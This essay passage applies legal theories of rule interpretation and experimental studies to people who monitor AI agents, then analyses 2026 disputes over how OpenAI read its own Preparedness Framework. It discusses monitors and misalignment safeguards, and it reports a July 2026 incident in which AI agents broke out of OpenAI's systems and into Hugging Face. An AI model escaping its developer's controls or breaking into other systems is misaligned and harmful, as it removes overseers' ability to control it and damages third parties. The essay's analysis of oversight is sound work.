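Both opinions used words and purpose, and the justices didn't divide as their reputations might suggest. Scalia joined Kagan's dissent, while Breyer joined Ginsburg. The same disagreement could arise over an instruction to report any agent that opens "passwords, access keys or other sensitive material". A monitor who reads the last phrase in light of the first two will report an agent only for opening something that gives access to a system, while one who reads it by itself will also report an agent that opens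 a patient's medical file.

### Absurd results and convenient purposes

The best argument against relying on a rule's words is that reading them literally can lead to ridiculous results. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel von Pufendorf discussed a law against drawing blood in the streets, which, taken literally, would punish a surgeon for an emergency operation. Schauer also cites real cases. In 1868, the US Supreme Court decided that an officer who arrested a mail carrier had not committed the crime of obstructing the mail. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit under the will of his grandfather, whom he had murdered, although both the majority and the dissent accepted that the statute on wills, taken literally, gave him the property.

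A textualist can reply that context would exclude some of these results, since people who talk about drawing blood in the street usually mean fighting. But context doesn't help much with the grandfather's will. There the textualist has to either accept an exception for absurd results, which brings purpose back in, or let the murderer inherit until the legislature changes the law. If someone overseeing an AI system waits for a safety procedure to be changed in the same way, the change may come too late.

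The corresponding argument against purposivism is that most rules have several possible purposes, and readers can choose the one that gives the answer they want. Hart's park rule could be meant to protect either quiet or safety, as Fuller pointed out. Both purposes exclude a noisy car, but they conflict over a silent electric scooter travelling at 20 miles an hour and a parked ice-cream van with a loud chime. A purpose can also be defined broadly or narrowly. The clergyman could come if the 1885 law was meant to keep out cheap manual workers, but not if it was meant to stop employers recruiting abroad.

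People under pressure are especially tempted to choose the purpose that suits them. An engineer who wants a hacking test to continue can argue that the alert procedure is meant to defend against outside attackers, so an alert about the company's own agents is irrelevant. A colleague who wants to stop the test can reply that it is meant to prevent any loss of control. Both readings are plausible, and if the procedure's purpose isn't written down, neither can prove the other wrong.

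Even a correctly identified purpose may not be a good one. Hart warned that a decision can be intelligent and purposive without being moral, and gave the example of a Nazi court that chose its sentences to keep the population afraid. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study, who put their employer's profits ahead of fairness, would also have been following a purpose.

### Following a rule that misfires

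Hart believed that legal rules are always open to exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Schauer disagrees. He argues that a legal system can require officials to apply a rule as written, even when the result is bad, so that "judges or bureaucrats or police officers" can't change it whenever they think, perhaps wrongly, that they know better.

A rule that is sometimes wrong can still be worth enforcing strictly, depending on how well people can recognise the cases in which it goes wrong. Suppose a procedure requires monitors to pause an agent after a certain kind of alert, and the pause is a mistake in 50 cases out of 1,000. A company that enforces the rule strictly makes 50 mistakes. If it lets monitors use their judgement, they might avoid 40 of the 50 mistaken pauses but also let 60 dangerous agents continue. With the ten remaining needless pauses, that makes 70 mistakes, even though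 the monitors recognised most of the cases in which the rule was wrong.

If better monitors let only 20 dangerous agents continue, they make 30 mistakes in total, and relying on their judgement becomes the better option. The comparison assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If an unnecessary pause wastes an hour and a missed danger leads to a break-in, the company should be much more willing to accept unnecessary pauses.

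Hardly anyone has measured these figures for AI overseers. In the nuclear simulations, two of the seven crews that skipped the safety injection step had missed a leak. That could support Schauer, although the other five crews had judged the situation correctly.

Schauer compares the judge to a lawyer who fights for a client and leaves justice to the court. A system may work best when the individuals in it don't always aim for the best overall result. A monitor could similarly pause an agent that seems harmless and leave the final decision to someone with more information. This works only if somebody reviews the pause. A company also needs a quick way to change strict rules, or it will keep repeating a mistake that its staff recognised months earlier.

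### When a rule is worth writing

The choice between a rule and a standard depends partly on how much work each takes to write and apply. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. The drafter of a rule does this in advance, while the people who apply a standard do it later, case by case. A rule therefore usually takes more work to write and less to apply.

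This gives a simple test. A rule starts to save effort after *n* cases, where

*n* = (extra cost of drafting the rule) / (saving per case).

Suppose a company could write the standard "stop if unsafe" and a short explanation in 40 hours. A detailed rule would take 400 hours, because staff would have to study past incidents and try out different thresholds. Deciding a case takes two hours under the standard and half an hour under the rule. The rule takes 360 more hours to write but saves 1.5 hours per case, so the company recovers the extra time after 360 / 1.5 = 240 cases.

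| Number of cases | Total hours with the rule | Total hours with the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 450 | 240 |
| 240 | 520 | 520 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 2,040 |

The detailed rule makes sense for an alert that arrives every day, while the standard is better for an emergency that happens twice a year. In AI oversight, a rule may also become outdated before it has saved as much time as it took to write. A company with 40 cases a month would need to use this rule for six months to break even. If a new model makes the thresholds useless after four months, the rule will have covered only 160 cases and taken 120 hours more than the standard would have.

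A standard can also become quicker to apply if monitors record how they decided each case and others follow those decisions. The company then gets something close to a rule without having to anticipate every case. The disadvantage is that the first monitor to face a new situation, perhaps on a night shift, may set the policy for everyone else.

Kaplow also considers whether people can find out what the law requires before they act. If a rule makes this easier to learn, their behaviour is more likely to reflect what the law demands. A standard whose meaning is settled only afterwards can't guide them as well. For example, an engineer who knows that a test must stop after two alerts can plan for it. If the procedure says only that the test must stop "if unsafe", the engineer has to guess what a manager will later call unsafe.

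Kaplow separates when to decide from how much detail to include. "Stop after two alerts" is a simple rule, but a drafter could instead write one with twenty conditions, and a tired monitor might apply "stop if unsafe" by looking at only one fact. People often object that rules are too crude because they cover some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones. A more detailed rule can fit more cases, but people have to find the relevant part and understand it, which can be difficult, as with Boeing's 50-page instruction on removing parts.

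### When the author of a rule also applies it

The author of a rule is an obvious candidate to settle the doubts that remain about its meaning. American courts have often accepted a government agency's reading of its own unclear regulation. The Supreme Court considered whether to end this practice in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019).

James Kisor, a veteran of the Vietnam War, first applied for disability benefits in 1982. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused because its psychiatrist found that he didn't have post-traumatic stress disorder. It granted the benefits after he reopened the case in 2006, but only from that date. Under its regulation, it could have paid him for the earlier years if it had overlooked "relevant" service records. Kisor had found two records confirming that he had been in a particular battle. The department decided that they weren't relevant, because it had never doubted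 that he was there. Kisor argued that a record was relevant if it related to any condition for receiving benefits. A lower court found both readings reasonable and accepted the department's.

The Supreme Court kept the practice but limited it, and told the lower court to reconsider the case. A court must first use all the ordinary tools of interpretation, including text, structure, history and purpose. It may defer to the agency only if the regulation is still "genuinely ambiguous". Even then, the agency's reading must be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect "fair and considered judgment". An argument that the agency invented to defend itself in court doesn't usually qualify, and neither does a new reading that surprises people.

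The requirement for an official position was a problem for the department because about 100 members of its appeals board, each acting alone, decided some 80,000 cases a year, and no decision was binding in other cases. The government's own lawyer doubted that one such decision could represent the whole department. An AI company has the same problem if it treats one content reviewer's decision as its official interpretation of a policy.

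Kagan's opinion gives several reasons for deferring to a rule's author. People who don't understand a memo usually ask whoever wrote it. An agency may know why it made a rule, which helps decide, for instance, whether a ban on liquids in hand luggage should include a jar of pâté. One official reading is also more consistent than dozens of court decisions. But Kagan concedes that the author's memory is less useful if the author never considered the problem, or if many years have passed. That will often be true of AI procedures, whose authors couldn't have known what later models would do.

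Whoever writes a rule may also take advantage of the power to interpret it, as Manning argued in detail in 1996. If an agency knows that courts will accept its reading, it has an incentive to write a vague regulation and decide what it means later, when it can see which meaning is most convenient. The people bound by the regulation then lose the protection of a clear text in advance.

In a part of the opinion that didn't have a majority, Kagan and three other justices replied that nobody had found a regulation that an agency had deliberately made vague for this reason. They argued that agencies have stronger reasons to be clear, because clear rules are easier to obey, businesses ask for precision, and a vague rule lets the next government reinterpret it. Gorsuch, who wanted to end this deference, objected that it makes a difference only when a judge thinks another reading is better, and that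 it systematically favours the government. Chief Justice John Roberts thought the two sides were closer than they seemed, because a court would usually find an agency's reading persuasive under the same conditions in which it should defer.

A company has weaker reasons than a public agency to write clear rules. When an AI company interprets its own safety framework, there may be no court to review its reading and no rival party waiting to take over. Its employees and customers can ask for precision, but the company doesn't have to provide it. Manning's worry seems more serious for a private safety rule than for a public regulation, although a rule may also be vague simply because someone wrote it in a hurry.

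Deference may give drafters a reason to be imprecise. Contract law takes the opposite approach. If a contract term has two reasonable meanings and nothing else settles the matter, courts generally prefer the meaning that is worse for the party who wrote it, a principle called *contra proferentem*. An insurer that fails to explain whether "flood" includes a burst pipe may have to pay for the damage. The insurer could have written a clearer policy, and the customer probably had no chance to change it. The principle also gives drafters a reason to be precise.

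The principle would be simple to apply to some AI safety rules. If a company promises to pause a test after a "serious" alert and the word is unclear, reading the rule against the company that drafted it means pausing. But the principle works badly when an unclear rule affects two groups of outsiders with opposing interests. If a company promises to report "credible" threats to the police, a possible victim would want a broad reading and a user who writes violent fiction would want a narrow one, and neither reading clearly goes against the company.

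## Experiments on how people judge whether a rule was broken

Legal theorists debate whether people should follow a rule's words or its purpose, but researchers can measure which one people actually follow. In the usual experiment, members of the public, law students or legal experts read short stories and judge whether a character broke a rule. None of these experiments tested people who oversee AI. Judging a story is easier in some ways than judging an alert on shift, because the story supplies the facts and usually states the rule's purpose, and a wrong answer has no consequences.

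### Four cases from one rule

The basic design separately varies whether a character violates the wording of a rule and whether the character defeats the rule's purpose. For example, if a park bans vehicles to protect pedestrians, the experimenter can write four stories, one for each combination.

| | Puts people on foot at risk | Puts nobody at risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses a vehicle** | Both: someone drives a car down a crowded path | Words only: someone drives a car through the park while it is closed and empty |
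| **Uses no vehicle** | Purpose only: someone gallops a horse down a crowded path | Neither: someone walks a quiet path with a book |

The words-only and purpose-only stories help show whether people judge by a rule's text or its purpose. A strict textualist would say the driver in the empty park broke the rule and the rider didn't, and a strict purposivist would say the opposite.

Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, gave all four kinds of story to 200 volunteers, most of them probably Brazilian. The rules covered shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. Participants judged that the character had broken the rule in 62% of answers to the words-only stories and 22% of answers to the purpose-only stories, with the odds of a "yes" about 5.6 times as high for the words-only stories. They therefore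 leaned towards the words, but a large minority excused characters who had plainly broken them. The 98 participants with some legal training gave similar answers (58% and 25%).

The park rule was the one exception to this pattern. Its words-only story involved a toy car, which most participants didn't consider a vehicle, so for them the story violated neither the rule's words nor its purpose. Hart had counted toy cars as a debatable case, so even researchers who study unclear rules can misjudge which cases readers will find clear.

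In an earlier experiment by the same team, 272 volunteers considered a restaurant that had banned dogs to keep them from bothering customers. Ninety percent thought a customer broke the rule by bringing in a silent dog in her purse, but only 48% thought so of a customer with a guide dog. Participants accepted that both animals were dogs and rated them as about equally unlikely to bother anyone, so neither the rule's wording nor its stated purpose can explain the gap. Participants may have known that many laws exempt guide dogs, or felt that a blind customer had done nothing wrong.

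### How the question changes the answer

People pay more attention to purpose when the question is about punishment. In *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) asked 81 people to imagine driving at either 57 or 87 miles per hour on a road with a limit of 55, whose stated purpose was safety. Most people in both groups accepted that they had broken the law (75% and 90%), but nobody in the 57 mph group thought they should get a ticket, while 88% of the 87 mph group did.

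The faster driver also breaks the words of the law by a much wider margin, so Garcia and colleagues tried a case without that difference. They showed 61 people a photograph of a car parked across a painted line, next to either a wall or another parking space. The rule was meant to stop drivers from blocking other cars. About 52% thought the driver deserved a ticket when the car was next to the wall, and 97% when it took up part of another space.

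Garcia and colleagues conclude that the perceived intention of a law determines blame "above and beyond" its wording. Their fourth experiment supports this less well. Sixty people imagined using a parking space reserved for cars with a disabled driver's licence plate. One group imagined being disabled but having borrowed a friend's car without the plate, and the other imagined having the plate but no disability. In the second group, 80% thought they had violated the law's intention, compared with 37% of the first. But 57% of the first group thought they should get a ticket, compared with 33% of the second. The difference in views about the ticket was not quite statistically significant, but it suggests that wording can outweigh purpose when the two conflict.

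The number of questions also affects people's judgments. In another experiment, with 364 people, Struchiner and colleagues used just the words-only and purpose-only stories. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the character had broken the rule, and some also had to say whether the character was morally to blame. Without the question about blame, average agreement was almost the same for words-only stories (3.46) and purpose-only stories (3.54). When the question was included, agreement rose to 4.58 for words-only stories but barely changed for purpose-only stories (3.45).

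One explanation is that readers who have just said a character did nothing wrong assume the question about the rule is about its wording. Another is that people find it easier to set their moral view aside once they have expressed it. Either way, the 62% and 22% in the first experiment may overstate how literally people read without such prompting, since the researchers had also asked those participants separately about the rule's words and its purpose.

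The same thing could happen with a content reviewer's form. A reviewer with a single box for "policy violation" might leave it empty for a harmless conversation that technically breaks the policy. If the form had a second box for "harmful", the same reviewer might tick the first and leave the second empty. The company would then record more violations, although neither its users nor its policy had changed.

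The order of questions can matter too. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), a paper on people who label data for machine learning, cites an experiment by Simon and Mahan on jurors. Those who first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act were less likely to return a guilty verdict. The labelling researchers found no significant difference between asking whether something violated a rule and asking whether it complied with one.

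### Moral judgement in disguise

When readers depart from a rule's words, they may be following their own morals rather than the purpose its author had in mind. Most rules in such experiments have a worthy aim, so the two usually lead to the same judgment. For *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023), Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues separated them by inventing rules with evil purposes. In one story, a family forbids its members to touch anyone outside the home. Half of the participants, 127 students on an Irish law course, read that the family wanted to avoid a dangerous virus. The other half read that it wanted to protect its racial purity.

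When a character obeyed the rule's words but defeated its purpose, the students' judgments depended on whether that purpose was good or evil. Their average agreement that the character had broken the rule was 3.96 out of 7 when the purpose was good and 2.30 when it was evil, which was not much higher than for a character who had done nothing against the rule. The students were therefore not simply deferring to the rule's author, since they would then have counted defeating either purpose as a violation.

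Facts about a character that had no bearing on a rule also influenced whether people thought the character had broken it. In one story from a second experiment, with 168 students, a blind customer took a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant that banned dogs. Some students read that the customer looked after the dog well, and others that the customer had put it in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation. Across four stories of this kind, average agreement that the character broke the rule was 2.60 for decent characters and 4.37 for blameworthy ones.

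The students may have said "broke the rule" only because they had no other way to express disapproval, so Flanagan and colleagues let another 213 people rate the character's morals separately. The difference in words-only stories was smaller (4.06 against 4.74) but still significant.

Feelings about the people involved can also influence professional judges. In a 2015 experiment by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, judges were more likely to cancel a credit-card debt if the borrower had spent the money on caring for a sick relative than on a holiday. An overseer could similarly be more likely to find a violation in a conversation with an unpleasant user than in a test run by a colleague they respect.

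### Less time, less literal

Flanagan and colleagues found that people applied a rule less mechanically when they were in a hurry than when they had time to think. They randomly assigned 359 people either to answer within four seconds or to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The table shows the percentage who said the character had broken the rule.

| Story | Rushed | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
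| Both | 94 | 96 |
| Words only | 52 | 67 |
| Purpose only | 43 | 26 |
| Neither | 7 | 6 |

Rushed participants barely distinguished between the words-only and purpose-only stories, while those who had to wait relied much more on the words. The researchers take this to mean that moral reactions come first and reflection weakens them. But the delayed group could also reread the story and had to explain their answers in writing, and either could have made them more literal even without extra time to think. Requiring monitors to write down a reason for each decision might also make them more literal.

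Four seconds is also much shorter than the ten minutes a monitor might have, and 15 seconds isn't long to reflect. The experiment can't show whether someone with an hour would read a rule more literally than someone with ten minutes.

People's judgments depend more on how easily they could have guessed a rule's purpose than on whether the character knew it. In a fifth experiment, 404 people read about rules such as a ban on phones in class. Everyone learned the purpose, which was obvious for some (getting students to pay attention) and obscure for others (reducing envy of classmates' gadgets). When the purpose was obscure, average agreement on a four-point scale was about 3.3 for words-only stories and 2.6 for purpose-only ones. When it was obvious, purpose-only stories scored higher, at 2.8 versus 2.6. Whether the character knew the purpose made no difference. In a sixth experiment, with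 1,204 people, how obvious the purpose was influenced even rushed answers.

So participants gave a purpose less weight if they wouldn't have guessed it from the rule, even though the story stated it. Suppose a company requires monitors to log every alert before closing it because its insurer checks the log. A monitor who assumes the log is for the next shift may skip logging alerts that wouldn't help a colleague. A monitor who knows about the insurer may still treat that reason as a technicality.

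### A replication with new stories

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, repeated the four-case design with 115 people. Half the design used Flanagan and colleagues' published stories and half used new ones. The rules included the ban on vehicles in the park. When the character's action went against the rule's wording, agreement that the character had broken the rule rose by about 3.1 points out of 7 with the old stories and 2.8 with the new ones. The rule's purpose also affected judgments in both sets. The basic pattern therefore doesn't depend on a particular set of stories, but this isn't an independent check because two of the three researchers had also worked on the 2023 experiments.

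The paper is mainly about whether AI models apply rules as people do. Across 13 models, the answers closely tracked people's. In one experiment with four newer models, the median correlation with human averages was about 0.91. But the models' answers generally varied less than people's. A company that used a model to predict how its staff would read a rule might therefore get the typical answer right but underestimate how much staff would disagree.

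Participants in all these experiments also saw one rule at a time, while a content reviewer works from a whole policy. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) suggests that this difference could matter, at least for AI judges. The models tested judged a rule violated less often when they saw the full set of rules than when they saw that rule alone. People may not become more lenient in the same way, but a company could test this cheaply by showing some reviewers only the relevant page.

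### Why people who have to agree settle on the words

A person judging alone whether a rule was broken can go by whatever seems right, but someone who has to give the same answer as a colleague must also predict what the colleague will say. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022) studied how this affects judgements in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, a set of studies with 5,794 participants. In a two-player game, the researchers rewarded people for matching each other's judgements about whether someone had broken a rule, without letting them communicate. Players with this incentive kept more closely to the rule's literal meaning.

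This happens because the words provide a focal point, an answer that each player expects the other to choose. In the case of the driver in the empty park, a player who thinks the rule is about safety will see no violation. But the other player may think the rule is meant to protect the grass, in which case the driver did break it. Neither can find out what the other thinks, but both can be fairly sure that the other regards a car as a vehicle.

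If half of all players think the driver defeated the rule's purpose and half don't, two players who each judge by purpose will agree only half the time (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5). If 95% of players think a car is a vehicle, two players who both judge by the rule's wording will agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). A player who wants to match another player's answer therefore has a good reason to give the literal one, even if they find it silly.

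This works only if the words have a clear meaning. "Escalate serious cases" has no literal reading that two monitors could both settle on. They might look for another focal point, such as a number elsewhere in the procedure or what the team did last time, but the game doesn't test that.

Agreement also doesn't show that a judgment is accurate. A company that rates content reviewers by how often they agree with each other gives them much the same incentive as the players had. Its agreement figures could improve because reviewers have all started to read the policy literally, even where a literal reading lets dangerous material through.

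Hannikainen and colleagues also ran a survey experiment in 15 countries. People generally relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit, but the strength of this tendency varied markedly between countries because moral views influenced their judgements to different degrees. An AI company with reviewers in several countries might therefore get different decisions from the same text, even if it is translated perfectly.

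Legal experts were more literal than laypeople because they more readily disregarded their moral views of the act. The legally trained volunteers in the Brazilian research showed no such tendency, perhaps because most were still students. Legal expertise also differs from AI expertise. A security engineer knows a lot about what an alert means but may never have been trained to separate what a rule requires from what would be sensible.

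### Readers with something to gain

How an overseer interprets an ambiguous procedure can affect their workload, their team's release date or their reputation. Garcia and colleagues point to psychological research on motivated reasoning, in which people draw conclusions that suit them without realising it. For instance, someone who dislikes a health-insurance law may think it aims to expand government rather than access to care.

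Their own third experiment found no sign that people judge themselves more leniently than others. They asked 122 people about speeding, undeclared income and catching too many fish, with either "you" or "someone" as the offender. In both versions, whether participants thought the offender deserved a penalty depended on whether they thought the act violated the law's intention. But the fines were imaginary, so participants had little reason to bend the rule in their own favour.

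*Why people follow rules* (2025) reports four experiments in which 14,034 participants performed a task for real money instead of judging a story. They moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for the green light, but also that participants could go at any time and would earn most by moving as fast as possible. People still tended to obey the rule, although it was arbitrary and cost them money.

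This result is encouraging only for clear rules, because "wait until it turns green" leaves nothing to interpret. A participant who wanted the money had to break the rule openly. If the instruction had been to wait "for a reasonable time", the same person could have left after two seconds and still felt honest. Vague wording may therefore do the most damage among people who wouldn't knowingly break a rule, because it lets them serve their own interests without feeling that they have.

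### How to test this on overseers

The experiments suggest that overseers who have to act alike will read a procedure more literally than overseers who judge alone, and that those with a stake in the answer will choose the reading that suits them. A company could test both ideas with the four-case design. For example, it could use the instruction "Pause any agent that opens a file outside its assigned folder", which is meant to protect customer data. In the words-only case, the agent opens a list of public holidays in another folder. In the purpose-only case, it copies customer records from its own folder to a public website.

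The company could randomly divide its monitors into three groups and pay the first a bonus for matching an unseen colleague's decision, the second a flat fee, and the third a bonus for every agent that keeps running. If the coordination result carries over, monitors paid to match should pause the agent with the holiday list more often than monitors paid a flat fee, and pause the agent leaking records less often. Motivated readers in the third group would let both agents run, citing the rule's purpose to excuse the agent with the holiday list and its wording to excuse the agent leaking records.

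A monitor who expects a test may still answer more carefully than usual. To check, the company could add the same two cases to the ordinary alert queue a few weeks later, using simulated agents and invented records, and see whether monitors do what they said they would.

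## Disputes over how AI companies read their own safety frameworks

A company that decides its own model has crossed a danger threshold may have to delay a product or stop training, whereas a volunteer judging a story about a dog in a restaurant loses nothing by being strict. The company's safety committee and leaders settle such questions in private, but in 2026 critics twice accused OpenAI of misreading its own safety framework, and OpenAI responded publicly.

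These disputes show which readings a company is willing to defend, but not how its committee arrived at them. They arise only when an outsider notices a mismatch, and most of the outsiders quoted below work for groups that campaign for stricter AI rules.

### A law that holds companies to their own words

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives these arguments legal weight. It applies to large AI developers, which Fortune (2026) describes as those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that these developers must publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, follow it, and not mislead people about whether they have. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It leaves most of the framework's content to the company, so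 the company's legal duties can depend on a phrase its own staff wrote.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also puts OpenAI in charge of applying it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, but no similar provision names anyone to decide what a safeguard requirement means.

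### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed another set of safeguards

The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes obstacles to large-scale hacking by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that label. According to the safety report released with it, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed preset thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. Sam Altman was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high'".

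The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short of High because OpenAI judged it too inconsistent. On the test that OpenAI associates with consistency, the old model scored 87% and the new one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. The new model improved much more on simulated networks, where it completed 80% of the scenarios, up from 53%. The advisory group also weighs other evidence. Still, a model can apparently move up a level without improving much on the test for the skill it had lacked.

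A High rating in cybersecurity calls for safeguards against misuse by hackers. The framework also lists safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself uses its hacking skills against OpenAI's controls. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after that use had taken place. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that this monitoring would not have been adequate for the formal report on such safeguards expected under the framework.

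In a note in the system card, OpenAI explained why it didn't think it needed the safeguards yet. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that High cybersecurity capability alone required them. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

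The Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of violating its safety framework and therefore California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

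### Reading the disputed passage by its words

Four parts of the framework bear on the dispute.

| Part of the framework | Relevant content |
|---|---|
| Risks listed for High cybersecurity | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks |
| Safeguards listed for High cybersecurity | "Safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |
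| Possible responses to long-range autonomy | A "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
| Appendix on misaligned models | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of five claims that can show the safeguards are sufficient |

The critics' reading of these words is better. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears where OpenAI describes the danger, and the list of what OpenAI must do contains no such condition. The appendix also treats a lack of autonomy as an argument OpenAI can make in its safeguards report, which would be odd if a lack of autonomy exempted OpenAI from writing one.

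OpenAI's reading is still possible. The framework presents safeguards as responses to the risks listed beside them, and the cybersecurity entry lists two. Misuse safeguards address the risk that hackers will launch more attacks, and misalignment safeguards address the risk that a model will escape OpenAI's controls. The entry mentions the second risk only for models with long-range autonomy, so a reader could reasonably infer that OpenAI doesn't need misalignment safeguards when that risk is absent.

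The third row of the table is harder for either side to use as evidence. Taken literally, it calls for a misalignment report on any model rated High. OpenAI had already rated several models High in biology, so under that reading it would have had to report on them too. But the framework calls these measures "potential" responses, and OpenAI could say that this one applies only to models with long-range autonomy.

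The definitions also overlap. A model that can automate a whole hacking operation is already close to having long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's extra condition would make little difference for it. The condition matters more for a model that qualifies as High because it finds and exploits flaws but can't run an operation alone. OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High by both routes.

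Most people who have interpreted the passage did so after the argument began, when they knew which reading would embarrass OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, is useful because it was written before anyone had a model to defend or attack. It describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and does not mention autonomy there as a further condition. This supports the critics, though it is one reader's summary and not a close study of the wording.

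### Reading it by its purpose

The purpose of the safeguards seems at first to support OpenAI's position. They are meant to stop a model skilled at hacking from escaping the company's control, and a model that loses track of its plan after a few steps is unlikely to escape. Building elaborate defences against such a model would take staff away from more urgent work.

But this argument depends on knowing that the model lacks long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations" for this. It relied instead on proxy tests of related abilities, such as TerminalBench. OpenAI told Nolan that the model hadn't demonstrated long-range autonomy on these tests and that internal experts, including the advisory group, agreed. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

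The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it.

OpenAI acted as if the model had High cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule that out, but it acted as if the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no good test for it. The difference has some justification, because the model had passed every hacking threshold, while OpenAI believed its proxies for autonomy suggested the model lacked this ability. But if the purpose of the framework is to have protection ready before a dangerous ability becomes obvious, a missing test is a reason for more caution. The lenient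 assumption was also convenient, since OpenAI did not yet have monitoring that would have met the stricter requirement.

### What a clarification on release day can settle

The note in the system card settled how OpenAI meant to act from then on. Staff applying the framework to the next model knew which condition to check, and outsiders could hold the company to it. Publishing the note was also better than quietly following an unexpected reading.

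OpenAI's note couldn't settle what the framework had required before the note was published. If the framework had always included the autonomy condition, OpenAI had complied. If the note added the condition, OpenAI had changed the rule just when the old version became inconvenient. OpenAI calls the note a clarification, but it includes no earlier draft, minutes or training material to show that anyone at the company had read the passage this way in 2025. Such records could largely resolve the question. Without them, a court that followed *Kisor* would have reason to be wary of an interpretation offered so late, and a court that read unclear terms against their drafter would favour the critics.

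A note in a system card also doesn't amend the framework, under which the advisory group reviews proposed changes and OpenAI's leadership approves them. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the rule before releasing the model. That would have given outsiders a chance to object while the decision was still open.

The note may have added to the confusion by describing the mistaken reading as one that would require safeguards for "any internal deployment" of a High model, whereas the framework refers to "large-scale" internal deployment. Neither document defines "large-scale". A company could comply with the critics' reading by letting only a few employees use the model, but it would have to decide how many employees make a deployment large-scale.

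### Whether a model had reached "Critical"

The second dispute followed a July 2026 incident in which agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated Sol as High, but several advocates said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached Critical. At that level, the framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

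A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools but no human help, it can find flaws that a software maker doesn't know about (zero-days) and build working exploits "of all severity levels" for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

 

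Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that under "a plain reading" the models had crossed the threshold, because they had worked alone over a weekend and chained several zero-days together. But he also thought the phrase "of all severity levels" was ambiguous. It could mean that a model must produce the most serious exploits, such as one that takes over the core of an operating system, as well as minor ones, or that exploits of any severity count. Under the stricter reading, it is unclear whether the July attack qualified.

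The words "many" and "critical" raise similar problems, since the agents broke out of OpenAI's systems and into one other company's. The strategy condition contains none of these words, so the advocates' case is stronger there. OpenAI could still argue that the attack wasn't "novel" or that its targets weren't "hardened". The framework's description of the danger supports the advocates, because it mentions hacking "OpenAI infrastructure" as one way a Critical model could lead to catastrophe.

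OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold, and promised a technical report instead. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, said that if this attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. On 7 August, OpenAI stated that it had assessed earlier models, including Sol, as High and not Critical. In that sentence, OpenAI didn't name the unreleased model or explain which words of the definition Sol had failed to meet.

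### What OpenAI accepted as Critical

The same announcement concerned a newer model, Astra, which had no part in the July attack. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold.

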